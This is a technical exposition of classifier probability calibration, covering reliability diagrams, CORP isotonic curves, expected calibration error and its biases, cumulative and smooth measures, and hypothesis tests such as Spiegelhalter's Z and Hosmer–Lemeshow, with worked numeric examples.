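In simulations with known probabilities, Fernandes Machado and colleagues trained decision trees of various sizes on 10,000 cases. The smallest had 5 leaves and could output only 5 different scores, so cases with quite different probabilities got the same score. The largest had 1,908 leaves, and its scores clustered near 0 and 1, far more extreme than the true probabilities. They recommend choosing a model whose scores have nearly the same distribution as the true probabilities or, where those are unknown, as an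 expert's estimate of them. This guards against both problems, but a matching distribution doesn't ensure that the right cases get the right scores. If A's scores were assigned in reverse order, 0.8 to group 1 and 0.1 to group 4, their distribution would still match that of the true probabilities, but their expected Brier penalty would be 0.465. The criterion can help only in choosing between models that already rank the cases sensibly.

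The paper also states, not quite correctly, that a well-calibrated score has the same distribution as the underlying probability. This holds if there is no grouping loss, but it fails for C, which is auto-calibrated and has a single score while the underlying probabilities take four values.

The irreducible loss depends on which features are available. In the four-group population it is 0.175. The extra feature imagined earlier splits group 4 into cases at 0.7 and cases at 0.9. If the two halves are equally common, adding this feature lowers the irreducible loss to 0.1725. A then has a grouping loss of 0.0025, although its scores and penalty have not changed.

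## Drawing a reliability diagram and measuring the gap

An evaluator must estimate the calibration curve c(s) from a finite record of scores and outcomes. A *reliability diagram* plots the estimate, with the score on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical axis. If the classifier is auto-calibrated, the points should lie near the diagonal. Several measures summarize the points' distance from the diagonal as a single number.

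Suppose an evaluator collects 20 cases from each of the four groups, and the event happens in 2, 6, 12 and 16 of them, respectively. The frequencies in this 80-case record equal the true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A real record would seldom match so well, but the exact match keeps the arithmetic simple.

### The procedure

1. Take cases that played no part in fitting the classifier. A decision tree shows why. It gives each case the event frequency among the training cases in the same leaf, so its scores match the frequencies in the training data exactly, however poor they are for new cases.
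2. Estimate the event frequency at each score and plot it against the score, together with the diagonal. If the classifier uses only a few scores, counting is enough.
3. Draw a histogram of the scores underneath. It shows how many cases lie behind each point and how sharp the classifier is.
4. Compare the gaps between the points and the diagonal with the gaps that chance alone would produce in a record of that size.

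On the 80-case record, classifier D has points at (0.05, 0.10), (0.15, 0.30), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.90, 0.80). At points above the diagonal, the event happened more often than the score implied, and at points below it, less often. D's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which indicates overconfidence. Underconfidence produces the reverse pattern. *Classifier Calibration* favours reading such diagrams sideways, because a forecaster can change the scores but not the event frequencies. Read this way, D's scores are too extreme and need to move towards the middle. A long horizontal stretch in a diagram means that cases with different scores have the same event frequency, so the classifier does not discriminate between them.

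### Choosing the bins

Many classifiers can output any number between 0 and 1, so hardly any score occurs twice. The usual solution is to sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot the event frequency in each bin against the bin's mean score. Some authors use the bin's midpoint instead, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against this because the scores may be unevenly spread within the bin.

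The look of a reliability diagram depends on the number of bins. *Classifier Calibration* redraws 123 rain forecasts from a 1920 publication using different numbers of bins. With ten bins, most forecasts look slightly too low. For instance, when the forecast was between 40 and 49 percent, it rained 8 times out of 15, or 53 percent. Forecasts in the 20s and 30s look very slightly too high. With five bins, the main pattern is that the higher forecasts are about 10 percentage points too low. A diagram with only two bins loses too much detail to be useful.

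Small changes in the number of bins can also alter the diagram substantially. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on 92 days in the summer of 2016. Using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins gave three drastically different diagrams, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike caused by a sparsely filled bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases do not solve the problem, because several cases often share a score that falls on a boundary between bins. The instability can persist even in large datasets.

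*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that changing the bin width reduces one kind of error but increases another. Narrow bins hold few cases, so their frequencies are noisy, while in wide bins, gaps of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose an evaluator puts D's scores of 0.15 and 0.70 in one bin. The mean score is 0.425 and the event frequency is 0.45, so the gap is only 0.025, although D's scores are 0.15 too low for half the cases and 0.10 too high for the other half.

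Dimitriadis and colleagues derive how the best number of bins grows with the number of cases when every bin holds equally many. With m bins and n cases, the variance of an estimated frequency is proportional to m/n, and the squared error from averaging over the width of the bin is proportional to 1/m². The two balance when m grows like the cube root of n, so eight times as many cases call for twice as many bins. A fixed number of bins generally leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The rule doesn't give the number of bins for a particular dataset, because the constants depend on the unknown curve. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) still calls the best choice for a given dataset and classifier an open challenge. Lane reports one experiment with 5,000 cases in which cross-validation, which tries each candidate on data held back from the fit,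 selected 14 bins, within the customary range of 10 to 20.

### The CORP diagram

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. Their approach is called CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based". It assumes only that the event does not become less likely as the score rises, and it fits the best non-decreasing curve through the outcomes. Statisticians call this *isotonic regression*, and the *pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) algorithm computes it:

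- Sort the cases by score. Each distinct score starts as a block of its own, with the event frequency among its cases.
- Go through the blocks from left to right. If a block has a lower frequency than the one before it, merge the two and give the merged block their pooled frequency.
- Compare the merged block with the one before it, and merge again if necessary.

Take six cases with scores from 0.1 to 0.6 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

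| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After merging 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After adding 0.4 to that block | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome at 0.3 is lower than the one at 0.2, so the algorithm merges them into a block with frequency 1/2. The outcome at 0.4 is lower than 1/2, so it joins the block, and the frequency falls to 1/3. The remaining outcomes cause no violations. The diagram plots the last row of the table against the first, and the block from 0.2 to 0.4 appears as a horizontal segment. Such segments are the bins, which the algorithm determines from the data.

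The last row also supplies the recalibrated scores for the decomposition of the penalty. The mean Brier penalty of the original scores is

(0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/6 = 0.218.

After recalibration, only the scores in the middle block are penalized, and the mean penalty is (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/6 = 0.111. The base rate in the record is 0.5, so always stating 0.5 gives a mean penalty of 0.25. Hence MCB = 0.218 − 0.111 = 0.107, DSC = 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139 and UNC = 0.25. As a check, 0.107 − 0.139 + 0.25 = 0.218.

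If we didn't assume a non-decreasing curve, the split would be useless here. Each score occurs once, so the event frequency at each score is the outcome, 0 or 1. The recalibrated penalty would therefore be 0, MCB would be 0.218, and DSC would equal UNC. When the frequencies already rise with the score, as D's do in the 80-case record, PAV leaves them unchanged, and the CORP terms agree with Murphy's classical ones. D's MCB on that record is 0.01125.

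Under any proper scoring rule, no other non-decreasing relabelling of the scores has a lower mean penalty on the record than the PAV curve. This guarantees that MCB and DSC are never negative, and other recalibration methods don't guarantee that. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 cases, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than binned estimates were, except for nearly flat curves, where a very small number of bins did slightly better.

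The four forecasts that the CORP paper examined for Niamey show what the numbers add. UNC was 0.244.

| Forecast | Mean Brier penalty | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 52 weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climatological reference forecast | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

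The ensemble comes from the European weather centre's world-leading system, yet it did worse than forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. Its diagram shows that this happened because large differences in the forecast corresponded to little difference in how often it rained. PAV assigned a frequency of 0.125 to all forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52, and 0.481 to all those between 21/52 and 42/52. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 92 days of data, differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence.

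The assumption that the curve never falls distorts the estimates of MCB and DSC when it is false. For A's scores in reverse order, which have a Brier penalty of 0.465, the true curve gives an MCB of 0.29 and a DSC of 0.0725, because somebody who knew the curve could still separate the groups. PAV would merge all the scores into one block at 0.45, giving an MCB of 0.2175 and a DSC of 0. CORP therefore treats a classifier that ranks cases backwards as one that does not discriminate. Few practitioners would object, since they routinely dismiss falling stretches of a reliability diagram as artefacts.

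### Two kinds of uncertainty band

Even an auto-calibrated classifier has points off the diagonal, because frequencies in a finite record vary by chance. The diagram can show this variation in two ways.

*Consistency bands* lie around the diagonal. To construct them, one assumes that the scores are correct, repeatedly draws new outcomes with those probabilities, and recomputes the curve each time. A 90 percent band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results at each score. It shows how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if the classifier were calibrated.

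*Confidence bands* lie around the estimated curve and show where the true curve might be, given this record. The procedure is the same except that it draws the new outcomes using the PAV-calibrated probabilities instead of the original scores.

The table shows 90 percent ranges for D on the 80-case record, calculated from the binomial distribution with 20 cases at each score. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the merging of blocks.

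| Score | Observed frequency | Consistency range | Confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 |

All of D's scores are wrong, but every observed frequency falls within its consistency range, two of them at the edge. Every confidence range includes the score but also values far from it, so eighty cases are too few to show whether D is calibrated. With 2,000 cases at each score, the ranges would be a tenth as wide, and the same four gaps would put every observed frequency well outside its consistency range.

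Dimitriadis and colleagues checked their bands in 1,000 simulated records per setting and found coverage generally close to the nominal 90 percent or slightly above it. For large records, they compute the bands with formulas from large-sample theory, which is faster than simulation. The estimate converges at the usual square-root rate if the classifier uses a fixed set of scores, but at the slower cube-root rate if its scores are continuous. Their calculations assume that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable. Consecutive days of weather may violate this, and then the bands are likely to be too narrow. For both kinds of band, the coverage applies to each score separately, so some point will often fall outside even if the classifier is calibrated. Formal tests have to allow for this.

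### Expected calibration error

The most widely used single number is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For a population it is E|c(S) − S|, the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. The usual estimate takes the difference between the event frequency f and the mean score s̄ in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |f_b − s̄_b|.

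D's gaps on the 80-case record are 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, each for a quarter of the cases, so its ECE is 0.10. (The sum for a multi-class classifier usually covers only the class with the highest probability, and then it measures confidence calibration.)

The choice of bins affects ECE as well as the diagram. If D's scores of 0.15 and 0.70 share a bin, ECE falls to 0.05. If all scores share a single bin, it falls to 0, because D is calibrated on average. In an unlimited population, merging bins cannot raise ECE, because the gaps can only cancel or add up to the same total.

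In a finite record, noise has the opposite effect. Suppose ten bins hold ten cases each, and every case has a score of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the number of events in a bin is rarely exactly 5. Its average distance from 5 is 1.23, so the average ECE is 0.123. ECE takes absolute values, so errors in different bins cannot cancel. With all hundred cases in one bin, the average ECE would be 0.040, and with one case in each of a hundred bins it would be 0.5.

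More data helps only if each bin gets more cases. A thousand bins with ten such cases each still give an average ECE of 0.123. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) call this a noise floor and prove that, if the bins become narrower while the number of cases per bin stays bounded, the average binned error of a calibrated classifier never approaches zero. Their version of ECE weights bins by width instead of by cases, but the mechanism is the same. With 32,768 simulated cases, their binned errors still varied widely with the number of bins, and no number was clearly best.

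An ECE therefore means little without the number of cases and bins. If D's scores were correct, a record with 20 cases at each score would still have an ECE of 0.057 on average, so D's observed 0.10 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. The bias also makes it unfair to compare the ECEs of two classifiers measured on test sets of different sizes.

Lane lists further faults in ECE. A small change in one score can move a case into another bin and make ECE jump. Errors on rare events also have little effect on ECE. If a classifier states 0.001 for events that happen 1 percent of the time, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds at most 0.009 to ECE. A classifier that always states the base rate is auto-calibrated, so zero is the right ECE for it, although this is also raised as an objection.

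Yet in small records, uninformative scores can have a lower ECE than correct ones. On a record with 20 cases from each group, A, whose scores are the true probabilities, has an average ECE of 0.072. C, which always states 0.45, has an average ECE of about 0.037, because its single score averages the noise over all 80 cases. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and is paid for a low ECE therefore does better by stating 0.45 for every case. Researchers call a calibration measure *truthful* if it removes this incentive, and *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) lists truthfulness among the criteria for judging calibration measures.

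### Subtracting the noise

Debiased versions of the error estimate the noise and subtract it. The calculation is simplest for squared gaps. If a bin has n cases with score s and event probability p, the expected squared gap between frequency and score is

(p − s)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term is noise. If f is the observed frequency, f(1 − f)/(n − 1) equals this noise term on average, so subtracting it leaves an unbiased estimate of (p − s)². (Lane prints the formula with the mean score in place of f, which is a good approximation only if the bin is nearly calibrated.)

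For D, the true mean squared gap is its MCB of 0.01125, and the noise on a record with 20 cases per score adds 0.00875 on average, so the uncorrected estimate would average 0.020. The correction removes this excess on average, but a debiased estimate can still be far from the true value when there are few cases. In the 80-case record, the frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities, so there is no noise to remove, but the correction still subtracts 0.009 and leaves only 0.002. For A, the corrected estimate is −0.009, which is impossible for a squared distance.

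Absolute gaps have no such exact correction. One method simulates new frequencies around the observed ones, calculates how far the average simulated ECE exceeds the measured ECE, and subtracts that excess from the measured ECE. *h-calibration* (2025) applies debiasing only to bins with equal numbers of cases, because equal-width bins may hold too few cases for a stable calculation, and a bin with one case would require division by zero. For squared gaps, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

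*V-ECE* (2026) points out that binned ECE fits a histogram to the calibration curve, and that the fit does not need to be accurate. Estimating the average absolute gap requires knowing only whether each score is too low or too high. For D, it is enough to guess that scores below one half are too low and those above it too high. Averaging over all cases, with Y − S for the low scores and S − Y for the high ones, gives 0.10 on the 80-case record, the same as ECE. Guessing the wrong direction for some scores makes the estimate too small on average, but only slightly if the gap at those scores is small. If the guess comes from separate data, noise no longer inflates the estimate. For a calibrated classifier such as A, the estimate would average zero whatever the guess.

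### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins altogether. They sort the cases by score and add up the differences between outcome and score:

C_k = (1/n) Σ (Y_j − S_j), summed over the k cases with the lowest scores.

The plot shows C_k against k/n. If the classifier is calibrated, the curve stays close to a horizontal line at zero. If scores are too low over some range, the curve rises there, and its slope equals the average gap. Two statistics summarise the plot. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic corresponds to the curve's largest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic corresponds to the difference between its highest and lowest points.

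On the 80-case record, D's scores imply 1, 3, 14 and 18 events in the four groups, while the actual numbers are 2, 6, 12 and 16. The running total of the differences is 1, 4, 2 and 0, which is 0.0125, 0.05, 0.025 and 0 after division by 80. The largest cumulative difference is therefore 0.05. (This takes the sum only after each complete group of equal scores, since the order within a group is arbitrary.)

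For a calibrated classifier, the standard deviation of the final sum is the square root of ΣS(1 − S), divided by n, which is at most 1/(2√n). In large samples with distinct scores, the largest distance from zero averages 1.25 times this standard deviation, and the range averages 1.60 times it. For D, this standard deviation is 0.039, so chance alone would typically produce a largest distance of about 0.05, which is the value observed. This is only a rough guide for D, which has four distinct scores, but it leads to the same conclusion as the consistency ranges.

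The noise in the cumulative measures shrinks as the number of cases grows, whatever the scores, because these measures have no bins that could contain too few cases. In simulations that kept the number of cases per bin fixed, the binned errors settled at about the same level for calibrated and miscalibrated classifiers, and only the cumulative measures distinguished the two.

The cumulative measures can also miss miscalibration, because errors of opposite sign at nearby scores cancel. Suppose a classifier uses 100 equally common scores that are alternately 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low. Its population ECE with one bin per score is 0.2, but the running total never exceeds 0.002. Errors that alternate so quickly are implausible for most classifiers, but the example shows that a cumulative difference is not an average gap. D's values of 0.05 and 0.10 differ for the same reason.

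### Smooth and distance-based errors

A *kernel* method also avoids bins. It estimates the event frequency at a score from all cases, giving more weight to those with closer scores. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weight declines, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE (2024) smooths the differences Y − S and sets the bandwidth equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

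The *smooth calibration error* gives each case a weight z between −1 and 1 and takes the largest possible average of z(Y − S). The weights of two cases may differ by no more than their scores do, so errors of opposite sign at neighbouring scores largely cancel. For D on the 80-case record, the best weights decline from left to right as fast as the rule permits, and the result is 0.034. (Lane describes this measure as signed, but it cannot be negative because weights of zero are always allowed.)

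These measures approximate the *distance from calibration*, which is the smallest average change in the scores that would make a classifier auto-calibrated. This distance can be much smaller than the ECE. In an artificial example, the event happens in half of all cases, and a classifier gives 0.499 to every case in which it happens and 0.501 to every other case. The event frequency is 1 at the lower score and 0 at the higher one, so the true ECE is 0.501. But moving every score by 0.001 to 0.5 would make the classifier auto-calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

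The right measure depends on the purpose. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure *testable* if it can be estimated from a finite record, and *actionable* if a low value protects people who base decisions on the scores.

ECE is an upper bound on the average loss from trusting the scores. Suppose the precaution from the earlier examples costs θ against a loss of 1, and a user takes it when the score S exceeds θ. The user makes the wrong choice only if S and the true frequency c(S) lie on opposite sides of θ. The expected loss then rises by |c(S) − θ|, which is at most |c(S) − S| because θ lies between S and c(S). Averaging over all cases gives the bound. For D and θ = 0.25, the only mistake is to omit the precaution in group 2, which adds 0.05 for a quarter of the cases, or 0.0125 on average. This is well below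 D's ECE of 0.10.

But ECE is not testable if scores are continuous, because each score occurs at most once in the record and the event frequency could differ arbitrarily between neighbouring scores. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. In the artificial case above, a user who loses 0.5 by taking the precaution would take it exactly when the event was not going to happen. Their average loss would be 0.75, compared with 0.5 for somebody who treated every case alike, even though the distance from calibration is only 0.001.

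Rossellini and colleagues propose *cutoff calibration error*, which assesses calibration over intervals of scores, and show that it meets both requirements. The range of the cumulative plot is closely related, because it equals the largest total gap over any run of consecutive scores. In the artificial example, the scores below 0.5 make up half the cases and are 0.501 too low, so their total gap is about 0.25, which a measure based on intervals detects.

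### Which measure to report

Lane reviewed 82 measures and concluded that none is best for every purpose. An evaluator should therefore first decide what the number will be used for.

The CORP diagram with its bands is the best starting point for finding where the scores go wrong, because it has no settings to adjust and anyone can reproduce it. Its MCB is the natural number to report next to a Brier or logarithmic penalty, since it is one of that penalty's three parts. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) recommend it for comparing many classifiers at once. They plot each classifier's DSC against its MCB and add parallel lines that connect points with equal penalties, so one chart shows overall performance and the reason for it. MCB is biased upward in finite records, though PAV limits the bias by merging cases. If all hundred cases in the earlier example have a score of one half, PAV puts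 them in a single block and the average MCB is 0.0025, whereas the mean squared gap over ten separate bins would average 0.025.

Comparing a classifier with published results usually requires ECE. Lane favours bins with equal numbers of cases because they gave less bias than equal-width bins in an analysis with simulated data. In another large comparison, a version of ECE with 15 such bins did surprisingly well at ranking recalibration methods. Lane also recommends a piecewise linear fit to the calibration curve, which gave the best reliability diagrams in the same comparison. For testing calibration, Lane recommends debiased estimates, because tests that use the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated classifiers too often.

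Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue for cumulative differences when a regulator or a contract sets the standard, because an analyst who can choose the bins can choose ones that give a preferred result. Lane considers methods that rely on random draws less suitable for assurance, since repeating the calculation gives a slightly different answer. Cutoff calibration error has the strongest justification when people will act on the scores by comparing them with a threshold. The smooth and kernel measures suit training a classifier, which requires a quantity that changes gradually as the scores change.

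For small records, Lane also recommends reporting the square root of the Brier penalty, because it is a stable upper bound on the calibration error. The bound is often too loose to help. For D it is 0.43, while the root of the mean squared gap is 0.106. No measure makes up for a lack of data. The same analysis found, using simulated data, that reliably detecting a calibration error of 10 percent takes at least 500 cases, and detecting an error of 2 percent takes 10,000.

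## Testing calibration with averages, regressions and groups

Classifier D has an ECE of 0.10 on the 80-case record, while a calibrated classifier with the same scores would have an average ECE of 0.057 from noise alone. A hypothesis test expresses such a comparison as a probability. The evaluator starts from the *null hypothesis* that the classifier is auto-calibrated, then computes a test statistic from the record. The *p-value* is the probability that a calibrated classifier would produce a value at least as extreme. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of miscalibration.

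The null hypothesis is the definition of auto-calibration with the score moved to the left-hand side:

E[Y − S | S] = 0.

Tsyplakov turns conditions of this kind into tests. Let l be any function of the score. Among cases with the same score, l(S) is a constant and Y − S averages zero, so over all cases

E[l(S)(Y − S)] = 0.

The error Y − S of an auto-calibrated classifier is uncorrelated with every function of the score. Each function l therefore gives a test of whether the average of l(S)(Y − S) over the record is too far from zero. Conversely, if E[l(S)(Y − S)] = 0 for every l, then taking l(S) = c(S) − S gives E(c(S) − S)² = 0. This expectation is the miscalibration term of the Brier penalty, so the classifier is auto-calibrated.

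To judge how far is too far, the evaluator needs the variance. Under the null hypothesis, a case with score S has probability S of an event, so the variance of Y − S is S(1 − S). If the cases are independent,

z = Σ l(S)(Y − S) / √( Σ l(S)² S(1 − S) )

has approximately a standard normal distribution in a large record, and a value beyond ±1.96 gives p < 0.05. An evaluator can also use several functions at once. The squared deviations, adjusted for their correlations, then add up to a statistic with a chi-squared distribution. Its *degrees of freedom* equal the number of functions, and so does its average value under the null hypothesis.

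A test built from fewer functions than the classifier has distinct scores will miss some pattern of errors, however large the record, because errors at different scores can cancel in the weighted sum. In Tsyplakov's simulations, the rejection rate depended strongly on the kind of miscalibration. The simulations used forecasts of a number rather than a 0/1 outcome, with 150 forecasts per series, and tested whether the errors were correlated with the mean of the forecast distribution. At the 5 percent level, the test rejected the ideal forecast in 4.5 percent of series, a forecast with added noise in 99.8 percent, and an average of two calibrated forecasts, which is also miscalibrated, in only 17.4 percent.

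### The mean score

The simplest choice is l(S) = 1, which compares the number of events with the sum of the scores. For D, both equal 36 on the 80-case record, so z = 0 and p = 1. More data would not help, because D is calibrated on average.

The test does detect a general shift. Adding 0.1 to each of A's scores raises the expected number of events to 44, against 36 observed. The standard deviation is 3.74, so z = −2.14 and p = 0.03.

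The ratio of expected to observed events gives the same information. A ratio above 1 shows only that the scores are too high on average, although Lane describes it as a sign of overconfidence. D is overconfident in the sense that its scores are too extreme, but its ratio is exactly 1.

### Spiegelhalter's Z

In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test that compares the observed Brier penalty with the mean of S(1 − S), the penalty that the scores predict if the classifier is auto-calibrated. For a single case,

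(Y − S)² − S(1 − S) = (Y − S)(1 − 2S).

(Expand the left-hand side and use Y² = Y, which holds because Y is 0 or 1.) The difference between the observed and predicted penalties is therefore the moment with l(S) = 1 − 2S, and Spiegelhalter's statistic is

Z = Σ (Y − S)(1 − 2S) / √( Σ (1 − 2S)² S(1 − S) ).

D's Brier penalties add up to 14.9 on the 80-case record, while the total expected from its scores is 9.5. The difference of 5.4 has a standard deviation of 1.96 under the null hypothesis, so Z = 2.75 and p is about 0.006. A positive Z means the penalty is higher than expected from the scores, which usually indicates overconfidence.

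The manual of the statistics package Stata describes Z as a test of whether a Brier score is extreme. "Extreme" here means far from the value expected from the classifier's own scores. C's Brier score of 0.2475 is much higher than D's 0.18625, but it is exactly the value expected from C's scores, so Z is 0.

The construction works for any proper scoring rule ℓ. The observed penalty minus the predicted one is (Y − S) times [ℓ(S, 1) − ℓ(S, 0)], so the second factor replaces 1 − 2S. For the logarithmic rule, this factor is −log(S/(1 − S)). Lane lists the resulting average as the *entropic calibration difference* and says that it is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier. For D it is 0.178, with z = 2.71, almost the same result as Spiegelhalter's. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) derives another version from a weighted Brier penalty, because the ordinary Z tests calibration only over the whole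 range of scores.

Spiegelhalter's weights are positive below 0.5, negative above it and zero at 0.5. Suppose half the cases have score 0.2 and event probability 0.3, and the other half have score 0.8 and event probability 0.9. Every score is 0.1 too low, but the errors cancel when weighted by 0.6 and −0.6, so Z is zero on average. The mean test would easily detect this error.

### Fitting a line

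A regression of the outcome on the score checks the general level and the spread together. Economists use it under the name of Mincer and Zarnowitz, who proposed it in 1969. The evaluator fits

Y = α + βS + error

by least squares. If the classifier is auto-calibrated, the best-fitting line in the population has intercept α = 0 and slope β = 1. For D on the 80-case record, the intercept is 0.118 and the slope is 0.738. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too spread out. The line maps 0.05 to 0.155 and 0.90 to 0.782, which moves both scores towards the middle.

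Testing whether (α, β) = (0, 1) amounts to using the functions 1 and S together. With the variance S(1 − S) from the null hypothesis, the statistic is 7.64 on 2 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.02. Regression software usually estimates the variance from the residuals instead. With standard errors that allow for unequal variances, the statistic is 4.53 and p = 0.10. The statistics differ because D's extreme scores imply less random variation than the outcomes have. Using the null variance is legitimate because calibration implies it, but it requires independent cases.

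A straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The statistician David Cox avoided this in 1958 by fitting the line on the scale of log odds, where logit S = log(S/(1 − S)):

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β logit S.

An auto-calibrated classifier again has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For D, maximum likelihood gives an intercept of −0.02 and a slope of 0.63, so shrinking D's log odds by about a third brings its scores close to the observed frequencies. A likelihood-ratio test comparing this line's fit with that of the original scores gives a statistic of 5.84 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.05). The method cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their log odds are infinite.

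Intercept 0 and slope 1 are necessary for auto-calibration but not sufficient. The following classifier gives four equally common scores, all of them wrong.

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Error (probability minus score) | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The errors add up to zero, so the classifier passes the mean test. They also add up to zero when multiplied by the scores (0.02 − 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.08), so the least-squares line is the diagonal. Spiegelhalter's weight 1 − 2S is a linear function of the score, so his test cannot detect the errors either. The predicted and actual Brier penalties are both 0.20, although recalibration would lower the penalty to 0.19. Cox's line also misses the errors, because they are symmetric about 0.5.

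Krüger and Ziegel say that auto-calibration coincides with the null hypothesis of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which is that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. This is true if the regression equation gives the event probability at every score, because the calibration curve is then a straight line, determined by its intercept and slope. Without that assumption, the least-squares line can have intercept 0 and slope 1 even if the classifier is not auto-calibrated. Krüger and Ziegel also show that a slope of 1 is enough if forecast and outcome are jointly normal with equal means, but a 0/1 outcome is never normal. Intercept 0 and slope 1 are enough for a classifier with only two scores, such as B, because the fitted line passes through both points of its calibration curve.

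### Hosmer–Lemeshow groups

In 1980 the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed a test that compares observed and expected events group by group. For a group g of n cases with mean score s̄, let o be the number of events and e the sum of the scores. The statistic is

HL = Σ (o − e)² / (n s̄(1 − s̄)), summed over the groups.

In the terms used above, each group has a function equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. The usual version sorts the cases by score and splits them into ten groups of equal size. Another splits the score range into ten equal intervals. If scores vary within a group, n s̄(1 − s̄) is slightly larger than the exact variance, which is the sum of S(1 − S) over the group.

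D's four scores form natural groups for a chi-squared test. On the 80-case record, the groups contribute 1.05, 3.53, 0.95 and 2.22 to the statistic, for a total of 7.76. With 4 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.10. Different tests therefore give very different results on the same record.

| Test | Functions of the score | Statistic for D | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | z = 0 | 1.00 |
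| Spiegelhalter | 1 − 2S | Z = 2.75 | 0.006 |
| Straight line | 1 and S | 7.64 on 2 degrees of freedom | 0.02 |
| Cox | 1 and logit S | 5.84 on 2 degrees of freedom | 0.05 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | one for each score | 7.76 on 4 degrees of freedom | 0.10 |

The grouped total of 7.76 captures every possible pattern of errors across the four scores, and the straight-line test accounts for 7.64 of it. Spiegelhalter's Z tests only one function, but its square, 7.59, is nearly as large. D's errors lie almost entirely in the direction that Z tests, so the extra degrees of freedom in the grouped test add almost nothing to the statistic and raise the value needed to reject. Lane cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker p-values than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test after researchers deliberately spoiled the scores of a calibrated classifier. Neither test is more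 powerful in general, and an evaluator who runs all five tests and reports the smallest p-value will reject calibrated classifiers too often.

The grouped test detects the classifier that passed the others. With 100 cases at each score and event frequencies equal to the true probabilities, HL is 6.25 + 4.17 + 4.17 + 6.25 = 20.8, and p is about 0.0003. With 20 cases at each score, HL would be 4.17 and p would be 0.38.

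The test result depends on the groups. If scores 0.2 and 0.4 form one group and 0.6 and 0.8 another, the errors cancel within each group and the test cannot detect them. For D, two such groups, with the exact variance, give a statistic of 7.24 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.03). Three groups that combine the middle scores, 0.15 and 0.70, give 3.42 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.33). An evaluator should therefore fix the groups before looking at the outcomes.

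The order of tied cases can also change the result of a Hosmer–Lemeshow (HL) test. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, analysed a beetle dataset in which many cases shared a fitted probability. When the file listed events first within each set of ties, group boundaries separated events from non-events, and the HL statistic was 48.6, with p below 10⁻⁷. Random orders of the same cases gave p-values from 0.006 to 0.78. They recommend breaking ties at random or keeping tied cases in one group.

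### Degrees of freedom

Most descriptions of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, including Lane's, give its degrees of freedom as the number of groups minus 2. Hosmer and Lemeshow arrived at this number for a logistic regression tested on the data used to fit it. Fitting the intercept makes the fitted probabilities sum to the number of events, which removes exactly one degree of freedom. Ebrahim and colleagues explain that fitting the slope removes nearly one more. In their five simulation designs with ten groups, the mean of the limiting distribution ranged from 7.57 to 8.00, close to the 8 given by the number of groups minus 2.

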